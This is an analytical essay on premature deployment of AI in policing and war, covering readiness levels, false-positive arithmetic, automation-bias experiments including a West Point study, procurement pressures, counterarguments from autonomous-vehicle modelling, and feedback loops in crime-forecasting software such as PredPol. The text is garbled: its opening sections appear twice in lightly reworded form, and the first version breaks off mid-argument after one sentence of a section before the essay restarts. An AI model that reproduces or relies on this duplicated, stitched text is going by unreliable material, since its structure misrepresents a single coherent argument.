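# Premature Deployment of AI in Policing and War

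## The argument, and how to tell whether a system is ready

Police and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do alone. This software learns patterns from data and turns them into predictions, recommendations or actions. Police use it to forecast crime, match faces against photograph databases and draft reports. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer drones. Many of these products are decision-support systems, which rank, flag or recommend while a person formally decides. Others are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once they are activated.

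One criticism of this trend is that institutions adopt immature systems. People can accept this criticism without believing that machines should never do such work. A system is immature if nobody has established its error rate and how it fails under the conditions in which people will use it. Premature deployment is the use of an immature system for decisions that can deprive someone of liberty or life. Maturity depends on how well people understand a system's errors, not on how few it makes, so even an excellent system is immature if nobody has tested it in the field.

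The argument runs as follows:

1. The task is grave, so a single error can put an innocent person in a cell or kill them.
2. Nobody has yet mapped how the system fails in real use.
3. The people who are supposed to catch its errors tend to defer to it.
4. Competition and deadlines reward whoever fields it early.
5. Therefore harm comes before knowledge: the institution learns how the system fails from the people it has hurt.

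The argument depends heavily on the claim that human reviewers defer to the system. If they reliably caught wrong outputs, a failure nobody had mapped would do little more than waste their time.

### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest case for doubting that deployed systems work. It criticizes what it calls the functionality assumption, the habit of debating whether a product is fair, transparent or open to misuse before asking whether it does its job. The researchers started with a crowdsourced repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm, and sorted them by cause. Some products attempted impossible tasks. The researchers put many crime-forecasting tools in this category because accurate data on when and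 where crimes occur does not exist. Other products were badly engineered, failed only after deployment, or came with claims that the seller could not support. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted this taxonomy.

One of their cases illustrates nearly the whole argument. After the BBC exposed cheating in the English tests that foreign students took in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked the expertise to validate these results and at that stage sought no expert opinion on them, but it started cancelling visas anyway. Experts on the two sides later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that range applies to the roughly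 34,000 invalid results, between a few hundred and about ten thousand of the accusations were false. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the allegation.

Raji and colleagues selected their 283 cases because something had gone wrong in each. The cases therefore establish that broken products reach the public and show how they break, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of products is broken.

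### Why readiness is harder to judge for learned systems

The US Department of Defense grades new technology on Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the finished system has worked in operation). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale misleads when a system has learned its behaviour from data. A target-recognition model might reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on the first input that differs from its training examples.

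Mechanical parts, they note, typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. Learned systems often do not, partly because of their training data. A vision model trained mostly on desert images may struggle in jungle, and inspecting the hardware won't reveal this. Conditions also change. Fog can roll in, or an enemy who has worked out what the model looks for can repaint his vehicles. Operators can make a good system useless by ignoring it, and they can cause deaths if they trust a bad one. Developers also retrain these models, so a system that was ready when it was approved may not be ready later.

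Browne and Bailey would keep the staged levels and add five gates. Alignment means that outputs stay within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. Justified confidence means that test results, including false-positive rates and behaviour under stress, support trusting the system for the particular mission. Governance covers audits, version control, monitoring and a way to switch the system off. Data readiness means that the training and test data suit the mission, and human readiness means that the operators' training and procedures do. The checklist is sensible, but it relies mostly on qualitative judgements, and somebody under pressure still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Browne and Bailey also concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible.

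Gathering that evidence is usually called test and evaluation. It consists of formal trials, before and after fielding, that measure whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. The amount of testing required is easy to underestimate. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a face-matching system wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in a thousand, a tester therefore needs to try it on about 3,000 innocent people's faces without a single mistake. The tester then needs to repeat the test at night, in rain and with old cameras, because a system that passes in one condition may fail in another.

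### How a small error rate produces mostly wrong flags

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead a buyer. A false positive is a person or object that the system wrongly flags as the one sought. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of all innocent people checked whom the system wrongly flags. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the people sought whom it correctly flags when they pass. The base rate, *b*, is the share of those checked who really are the ones sought. What an officer holding a flag wants to know is the precision, the share of flags that are correct:

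$$\text{precision} = \frac{d \times b}{d \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people the police want. The system detects 90% of wanted people and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 9 of the 10 wanted people and about 100 of the other 99,990. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. A vendor could truthfully say that the system clears 99.9% of innocent people, even though more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent.

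Improving the detection rate barely helps, since precision would rise only to about 9% even if the camera caught all 10 wanted people. The false-positive rate matters far more. For even half the flags to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one innocent person in 11,000, and by the rule above, a tester would have to run over 30,000 innocent people's faces without a false flag to show that. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same system's precision would be about 90%. So a precision figure from a trial with many planted targets does not apply to an ordinary street, or to a city where fighters are a small fraction of the residents.

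### The person who checks

The standard remedy for low precision is a human in the loop, who must approve each action before it happens. In the example, an officer would look at 109 faces and discard the 100 wrong ones. This may work less well than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias causes errors of omission, when people miss something because no alert came, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, describes a strict way to measure errors of commission, which is to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their judgment to follow wrong machine advice.

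The effect is real, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on a data-labelling task, in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* reviews findings on time pressure, which are mixed.

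The most direct evidence on military decisions comes from an experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured image. They gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

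Two results bear on premature deployment. Reliance on AI advice rose with people's AI background up to about the middle level, then declined, so a little familiarity may be worse than none. When the adviser was still in testing, people on average switched their answers more often for the algorithm than for the human analyst.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the director of a mandatory course invited 529 cadets to take the survey, and 236 completed it for a trivial amount of course credit. The study compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 study who were 25 or under and had some university education. To test for automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

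| Measure | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy AI-advice trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice trials only, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of easy AI-advice trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets fell for wrong advice less than half as often, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background (the 95% intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap). This gives some hope that training can make human checks effective, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. The groups answered three years apart, the cadets volunteered, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The result also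 may not hold for tired officers approving strikes, since the cadets were looking at drawings of aeroplanes.

The near-identical figures for rejecting correct advice deserve less weight. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the table's total of 516 trials nearly matches the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets played five easy rounds, and 44% of those rounds included AI advice, which comes to about 519 trials. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

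In the same experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young civilians hardly distinguished the two. A sensible officer should make that distinction, provided the label is true. But if a ministry or a vendor calls an immature system thoroughly tested, the best-trained reviewers will relax their scrutiny the most.

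If the adjusted figures applied to the face-scanning example, a cadet would accept about 8 of the 100 wrong flags and a civilian about 18, compared with at most 9 correct ones. This is a rough comparison, meant only to show scale. The real figures could well be worse, because participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a flag sees the machine's answer first.

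Better software does not eliminate the problem, either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Some deference also has little to do with psychology. Raji and colleagues recount that when Idaho used a flawed formula to cut disability benefits, the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the result. An army could create the same deference if its procedures required soldiers to trust the algorithm.

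CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a related warning that the lessons of older automated weapons apply directly to newer systems whose builders tend to assume that "old stuff" no longer matters. One of those lessons is how hard it is for people to do the part of the job that automation leaves to them.

### Why institutions field systems early

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget, which is far too little to cause the abnormal growth in military spending that defines an arms race. He worries instead about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries cut testing short to field AI before their competitors do.

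His main illustration is the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft without AI that crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic phenomenon called the vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The pressure the manager described came from a budget deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the argument needs less emphasis on geopolitics than its proponents often give it. Investigators could count the tests the V-22 had missed because there was a planned list, but there may be no agreed list of tests for a learned system.

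Scharre also describes pressure against premature deployment. Militaries want equipment that works, and often build to tougher specifications than commercial firms do. But a slow program can still start production too early. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

*AI & Military Procurement* (Verbruggen, 2020) adds hype and salesmanship to the list of pressures, since buyers without technical staff deal with vendors who promise products long before building them. Verbruggen worried less about technology that plainly fails than about technology that only seems competent. She expected it to make soldiers complacent, give them wrong recommendations and tempt them to chase the software's metrics at the expense of the job. She thought image recognition worked well and the prediction of human behaviour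 worked badly, a useful distinction even if her examples are now old. A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum has since made the pressure official policy in the United States by ordering faster deployment.

### The replies

Defenders of early use point out that the people these systems assist or replace make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In 2018 CNA, an American defence research organisation, drew on battlefield experience to question the belief that having a human pull the trigger removes the risks of autonomy. Larry Lewis, who directed CNA's centre for autonomy and AI, made the same case at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*.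 He argued that humans are fallible, that autonomous systems could reduce both friendly fire and civilian casualties, and that wider human involvement may do more good than having a human make the final decision to fire. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, therefore ask how militaries could use AI to protect civilians.

These points are a fair objection to anyone who compares machines with perfection, but they don't justify deploying an immature system. Showing that a system is better than people requires knowing both error rates, and an immature system's error rate isn't yet known.

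The clearest numbers behind the claim that delay leads to more deaths come from road safety. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In the model, self-driving cars introduced in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, improve with use and save an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars reduces that estimate to 580,000. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run.

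However, the model starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, and RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car is that safe. The result is therefore a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't support deploying a system whose safety is unknown. The analogy with policing and war is also weaker than it looks, because a car's passengers and neighbours share its risks and benefits, while a man whom a camera wrongly flags, or a family near a wrongly chosen target, may get only the risk.

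The reply I'd expect a test engineer to press is that some faults appear only in use.

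## The argument, and how to tell whether a system is ready

Police forces and armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do alone. AI here means software that learns patterns from data and turns them into predictions, recommendations or actions. Police departments use it to forecast crime, match faces against photograph databases and draft reports. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer drones. Many of these products are decision-support systems, in which the software ranks, flags or recommends and a person formally decides. Others are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

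One criticism of this trend is that institutions adopt AI systems too early, while they are still immature. Someone can accept this criticism without believing that machines should never do such work. A system is immature if nobody has established its error rate and the ways it fails under the conditions in which people will use it. Premature deployment is the use of an immature system for decisions that can deprive someone of liberty or life. Maturity depends on what is known about a system rather than how well it performs, so even an excellent system is immature if nobody has tested it in the field.

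The argument runs as follows:

1. The task is grave, so a single error can put an innocent person in a cell or kill them.
2. Nobody has yet mapped how the system fails in real use.
3. The people whose job is to catch its errors tend to defer to it.
4. Competition and deadlines reward whoever fields it early.
5. Therefore harm comes before knowledge: the institution learns how the system fails from the people it has hurt.

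The argument depends heavily on the claim about deference. If human reviewers reliably caught wrong outputs, an unmapped failure would do little more than waste their time.

### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest case for doubting that deployed systems work. It criticizes what it calls the functionality assumption, the habit of debating whether a product is fair, transparent or open to misuse before asking whether it works. The researchers selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm, drawing on a crowdsourced repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and sorted them by cause. Some products were meant to do impossible tasks. The paper puts many crime-forecasting tools in this category because accurate data on when and where crimes occur does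 not exist. Other products were badly engineered, failed only after deployment, or were sold with claims that the seller could not support. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted this taxonomy.

One of their cases illustrates nearly the whole argument. After the BBC exposed cheating in the English tests that foreign students took in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, started cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not yet sought an expert opinion on them. Experts on the two sides later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that range applies to the roughly 34,000 invalid results,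 there were between a few hundred and about ten thousand false accusations. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the allegation itself.

Raji and colleagues selected their 283 cases because something had gone wrong. The cases therefore show that broken products reach the public and how they break, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of products is broken.

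### Why readiness is harder to judge for learned systems

The US Department of Defense grades new technology on Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the finished system has worked in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the scale is misleading for systems that learn their behaviour from data. A target-recognition model might reach level 7, which means a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs that differ from its training examples.

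Mechanical parts, they note, typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, but learned systems often do not. This is partly because of their training data. A vision model trained mostly on desert images may struggle in jungle, and inspecting the hardware won't reveal the problem. Conditions can also change, as when fog rolls in or an enemy repaints its vehicles after working out how the model recognizes them. Operators can also cause failures by ignoring a good system or trusting a bad one, sometimes with lethal results. And because developers retrain these models, a system that was ready when it was approved can become unready later.

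Browne and Bailey propose adding five gates to the familiar scale. Alignment requires outputs to stay within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. Justified confidence requires test results, including false alarms and behaviour under stress, that support trusting the system for the particular mission. Governance covers audits, version control, monitoring and a way to switch the system off. Data readiness requires training and test data that suit the mission, and human readiness requires operator training and procedures that suit it too. The checklist is sensible, but it relies mostly on qualitative judgements, and someone under pressure still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Browne and Bailey also concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible.

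Gathering that evidence is usually called test and evaluation. It consists of formal trials, before and after fielding, that measure whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. It is easy to underestimate how much testing this requires. By a standard rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a face-matching system wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in a thousand, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 innocent faces and no mistakes. The tester then needs to repeat the test for night, rain and old cameras, because a system that passes in one condition may fail in another.

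### How a small error rate produces mostly wrong flags

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead a buyer. A false positive is a person or object that the system wrongly flags as the one sought. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of all innocent people checked whom the system wrongly flags. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the people sought whom it correctly flags when they pass. The base rate, *b*, is the share of those checked who really are the ones sought. What an officer holding a flag wants to know is the precision, the share of flags that are correct:

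$$\text{precision} = \frac{d \times b}{d \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people the police want. The system detects 90% of wanted people, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100 of the other 99,990 people. Of some 109 flags, 9 are right, a precision of about 8%. A vendor could truthfully say that the system clears 99.9% of innocent people, even though more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent.

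Even if the camera caught all 10 wanted people, precision would rise only to about 9%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. For even half the flags to be correct, the system could flag no more than about one innocent person in 11,000, and by the rule above a tester would have to run over 30,000 innocent faces without a false flag to show that. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same system's precision would be about 90%. So precision measured in a trial with many planted targets does not carry over to an ordinary street, or to a city where fighters are a small fraction of the residents.

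### The person who checks

The standard remedy for low precision is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. In the example, an officer would look at 109 faces and discard the 100 wrong ones. This may not work as well as it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias causes errors of omission, when people miss something because no alert came, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, describes a strict measure of errors of commission, which is the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then accepted the machine's wrong advice.

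The effect is real, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on a data-labelling task, in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The findings on time pressure reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* are mixed.

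The most direct evidence on military decisions starts with an experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an image that hid some of the aircraft's features. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they presented the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

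Two results bear on premature deployment. Reliance on AI advice rose with people's background in AI up to about the middle level, then declined, so a little familiarity may be worse than none. When the adviser was still in testing, people on average switched their answers more often to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human analyst.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the director of a mandatory course invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a trivial amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier 2022 experiment, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. To test for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

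| Measure | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy AI-advice trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice trials only, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of easy AI-advice trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets fell for wrong advice less than half as often, and the gap survived adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background (the 95% intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap). This is encouraging evidence that training can make the human check work, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. The groups answered three years apart, the cadets volunteered, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The cadets were also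 looking at pictures of aeroplanes, so the result may not hold for tired officers approving strikes.

The near-identical figures for rejecting correct advice deserve less weight. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the trial counts don't seem to fit that description. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in 44% of the rounds, make about 519 trials, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

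The West Point cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young civilians hardly distinguished the two. Officers should give more weight to a well-tested system, provided the description is true. But if a ministry or a vendor calls an immature system thoroughly tested, the best-trained reviewers may be the ones who check it less carefully.

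The adjusted figures give only a rough sense of scale for the face-scanning example. They imply that a cadet would accept about 8 of the 100 wrong flags and a civilian about 18, alongside at most 9 correct ones. The real figures could well be worse, because participants in the experiment gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a flag sees the machine's answer first.

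Better software does not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Some deference has little to do with psychology. When Idaho used a flawed formula to set disability benefits, as Raji and colleagues recount, the officials who reviewed appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. An army could get the same outcome by writing trust in the algorithm into its procedures. CNAS, a Washington think tank, has published a warning that the pitfalls of older automation, including the difficulty of the role left to the human, apply directly to newer systems.

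### Why institutions field systems early

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that there is no AI arms race. An arms race is defined by abnormal growth in military spending, and AI spending is far too small to qualify. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Scharre worries instead about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries cut testing short to field AI before their competitors do.

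His main illustration is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft rather than an AI system, which crashed four times during development and killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, an aerodynamic phenomenon that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Because that pressure came from a budget rather than a foreign rival, the argument depends less on geopolitics than its proponents often suggest. Investigators could count the tests the V-22 had missed, but there may be no agreed list of tests for a learned system.

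Scharre also describes pressure against deploying too early. Militaries want equipment that works, and often build to tougher specifications than commercial firms do. But a slow program can still move ahead too soon. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, and still went into production before its first test flight.

Verbruggen (2020), in *AI & Military Procurement*, adds hype and salesmanship to the list of pressures. Buyers without technical staff deal with vendors who promise products long before building them. She worried more about technology that seems competent when it isn't than about technology that plainly fails. She expected it to make soldiers complacent, give them wrong recommendations and tempt them to put the software's metrics ahead of the job. She thought AI was good at recognising images and bad at predicting human behaviour, which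 is a useful distinction even if her examples are now old. The pressure has since become official policy in at least one country, the United States, where a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum ordered faster deployment.

### The replies

Defenders of early use point out that the people these systems assist or replace also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. In 2018 CNA, an American defence research organisation, drew on battlefield experience to question the belief that having a human fire the weapon removes the risks of autonomy. Larry Lewis, who directed CNA's centre for autonomy and AI, made a similar case in a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *The human-machine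 relationship*. He argued that humans are fallible, that autonomous systems could reduce both friendly fire and civilian casualties, and that broader human involvement may do more good than having a human make the final decision to fire. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) ask how militaries could use AI to protect civilians.

These points are a fair objection to anyone who compares machines with perfection, but they don't justify deploying an immature system. Showing that a system is better than people requires error rates for both, and for an immature system at least one of them is missing.

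The clearest numbers supporting the claim that delay leads to more deaths come from road safety. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, models the effect of introducing self-driving cars at different times. If the cars are introduced in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve with use, they save an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If they are introduced in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save an estimated 580,000 by the same year. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

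However, the model assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, and RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached that point. The result is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't justify deploying a system whose safety is unknown. The analogy with policing and war is also weaker than it looks, because a car's passengers and neighbours share both its risks and its benefits, whereas a man whom a camera wrongly flags, or a family beside a wrongly chosen target, may get only the risk.

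A more awkward objection is that some faults appear only in use. Another RAND text, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), notes that proving a car's safety by road tests before deployment would take decades or longer. Raji and colleagues have a category for failures that emerge after release, when users do things the designers never planned for. If so, it is impossible to know everything first, and the argument can only demand that developers and users find out as much as possible before the outputs have consequences. A police force can do this by running a camera for months and recording every flag without arresting anyone on that basis. A weapon is harder to test this way, because the trials don't include the enemy who will try to deceive it.

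Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to discussing military AI in such general terms. The term covers software for logistics, intelligence summaries, target recommendations and swarms of drones, and a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another. They are right, so we can settle the argument about premature deployment only for particular systems in particular jobs.

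### What evidence would settle it

The most important evidence about any one system is a comparison with the human process it replaces. Evaluators should give both the same cases under field conditions and count the wrong flags and missed targets for each. They should test the system together with the person using it, because automation bias appears only when the two work together. The total number of errors matters as well as the rate. Institutions often buy a system for its speed, and if they use it to make more decisions, they can halve their error rate and still hurt more people. For example, analysts who get 10% of 100 decisions wrong make 10 mistakes, while a system that gets 5% of 1,000 wrong makes 50.

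The argument would lose its force if an independent tester had measured the system's error rate before use and found it lower than the old process's, or if reviewers had been shown to catch nearly all the wrong flags. It is stronger where the first proper test came after the first arrest or strike, or where an agency deployed the system to meet a deadline despite a tester's objection. A high approval rate among reviewers is weak evidence by itself, because reviewers may approve most flags either because the system is accurate or because they check carelessly. Someone has to go back and check how many of the approved flags were wrong. Institutions have little reason to do that where there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly or legally be held to account. If an agency keeps no record of its wrong flags, its lack of reported errors is not evidence of a low error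 rate.

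## Crime-forecasting software in American cities

American police departments began using crime-forecasting software in the early 2010s. Some products forecast where crime will happen; the best known is PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. Others score how likely a person is to be involved in violence, as Chicago's Strategic Subject List did. A wrong forecast about a street mostly wastes a patrol, though it can also lead to needless stops of residents, while a wrong score can lead police to visit someone at home.

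PredPol works from police records of the type, date, time and address of past crimes. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes and assumes that one burglary, like one tremor, raises the chance of another nearby for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in map square *n* at time *t* as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta \omega e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

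Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, estimated from a year of records. Each earlier crime, at time $t_n^i$, adds risk that fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. In a trial in Los Angeles, the software re-estimated these numbers every day at 4 a.m., ranked the 150-metre squares in each police division, and mapped the top 20 for officers starting their shift. The formula has no term for race, income or anything else about the residents. Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues report in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* that the company sent police more than 5.9 million forecasts between 2018 and 2021, and that more than one in 33 US residents were potentially subject to patrol decisions based on them.

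In 2012, Chicago's police began using a list to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model behind it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the last two, which were used to predict risk over the next 18 months. Both used a person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been a victim of a shooting or serious assault, their arrests for violence and weapons, and the trend in their involvement in crime. Version 5 also used drug arrests and gang affiliation. Each person on the list got a score from 1 to 500, according to Chicago magazine. Everyone arrested in the previous four years was scored, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour, and by July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. A gunshot victim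 with no arrest record got no score, because the police had no identifying number for victims.

### How a forecast can confirm itself

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more. Each day the software forecasts more crime in the district with the higher count, and the patrol goes there and records one offence. Officers would have found one in the other district too if they had patrolled it. After 100 days, the record shows 160 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, and the forecasts will look right for every day when checked against the record.

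Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a less rigid version, in which a district with 60% of the recorded crime gets the patrol on about 60% of days. They proved that if the districts have equal crime, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on the starting counts. From 60 and 40, the first district's share would usually settle between 50% and 70%, and more patrolling would not correct it. Small real differences in crime make the imbalance worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

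That proof assumes that all the data comes from patrols, but residents also report crimes, which weakens the loop. The researchers simulated two Oakland districts where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. With patrol data alone, that share rose to 100%. If patrol discoveries and residents' reports carry equal weight, their formula gives about 60%, which is slightly too high but far from 100%. I therefore expect the loop to be stronger for drug offences, which officers often discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report. But when the researchers simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it still seemed prone to the loop even with many residents' reports in the data.

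Their correction is to discard some of what patrols find. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district, the department drops 90% of the offences they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. If the department starts with the 60–40 record and officers discover one offence a day, it sends 60% of patrols to the first district and keeps 40% of the discoveries made there. It sends the other 40% of patrols to the second district and keeps 60% of the discoveries. Each district then adds about 0.24 offences a day to the record. After 100 days the record is roughly 84 to 64, and the two shares keep moving towards equality.

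A department could make this correction without changing the vendor's code, because it only has to filter the data it feeds into the software. But it needs to know which offences its patrols discovered. The method also assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much occurs. The researchers concede that the correction may fail where this assumption is false.

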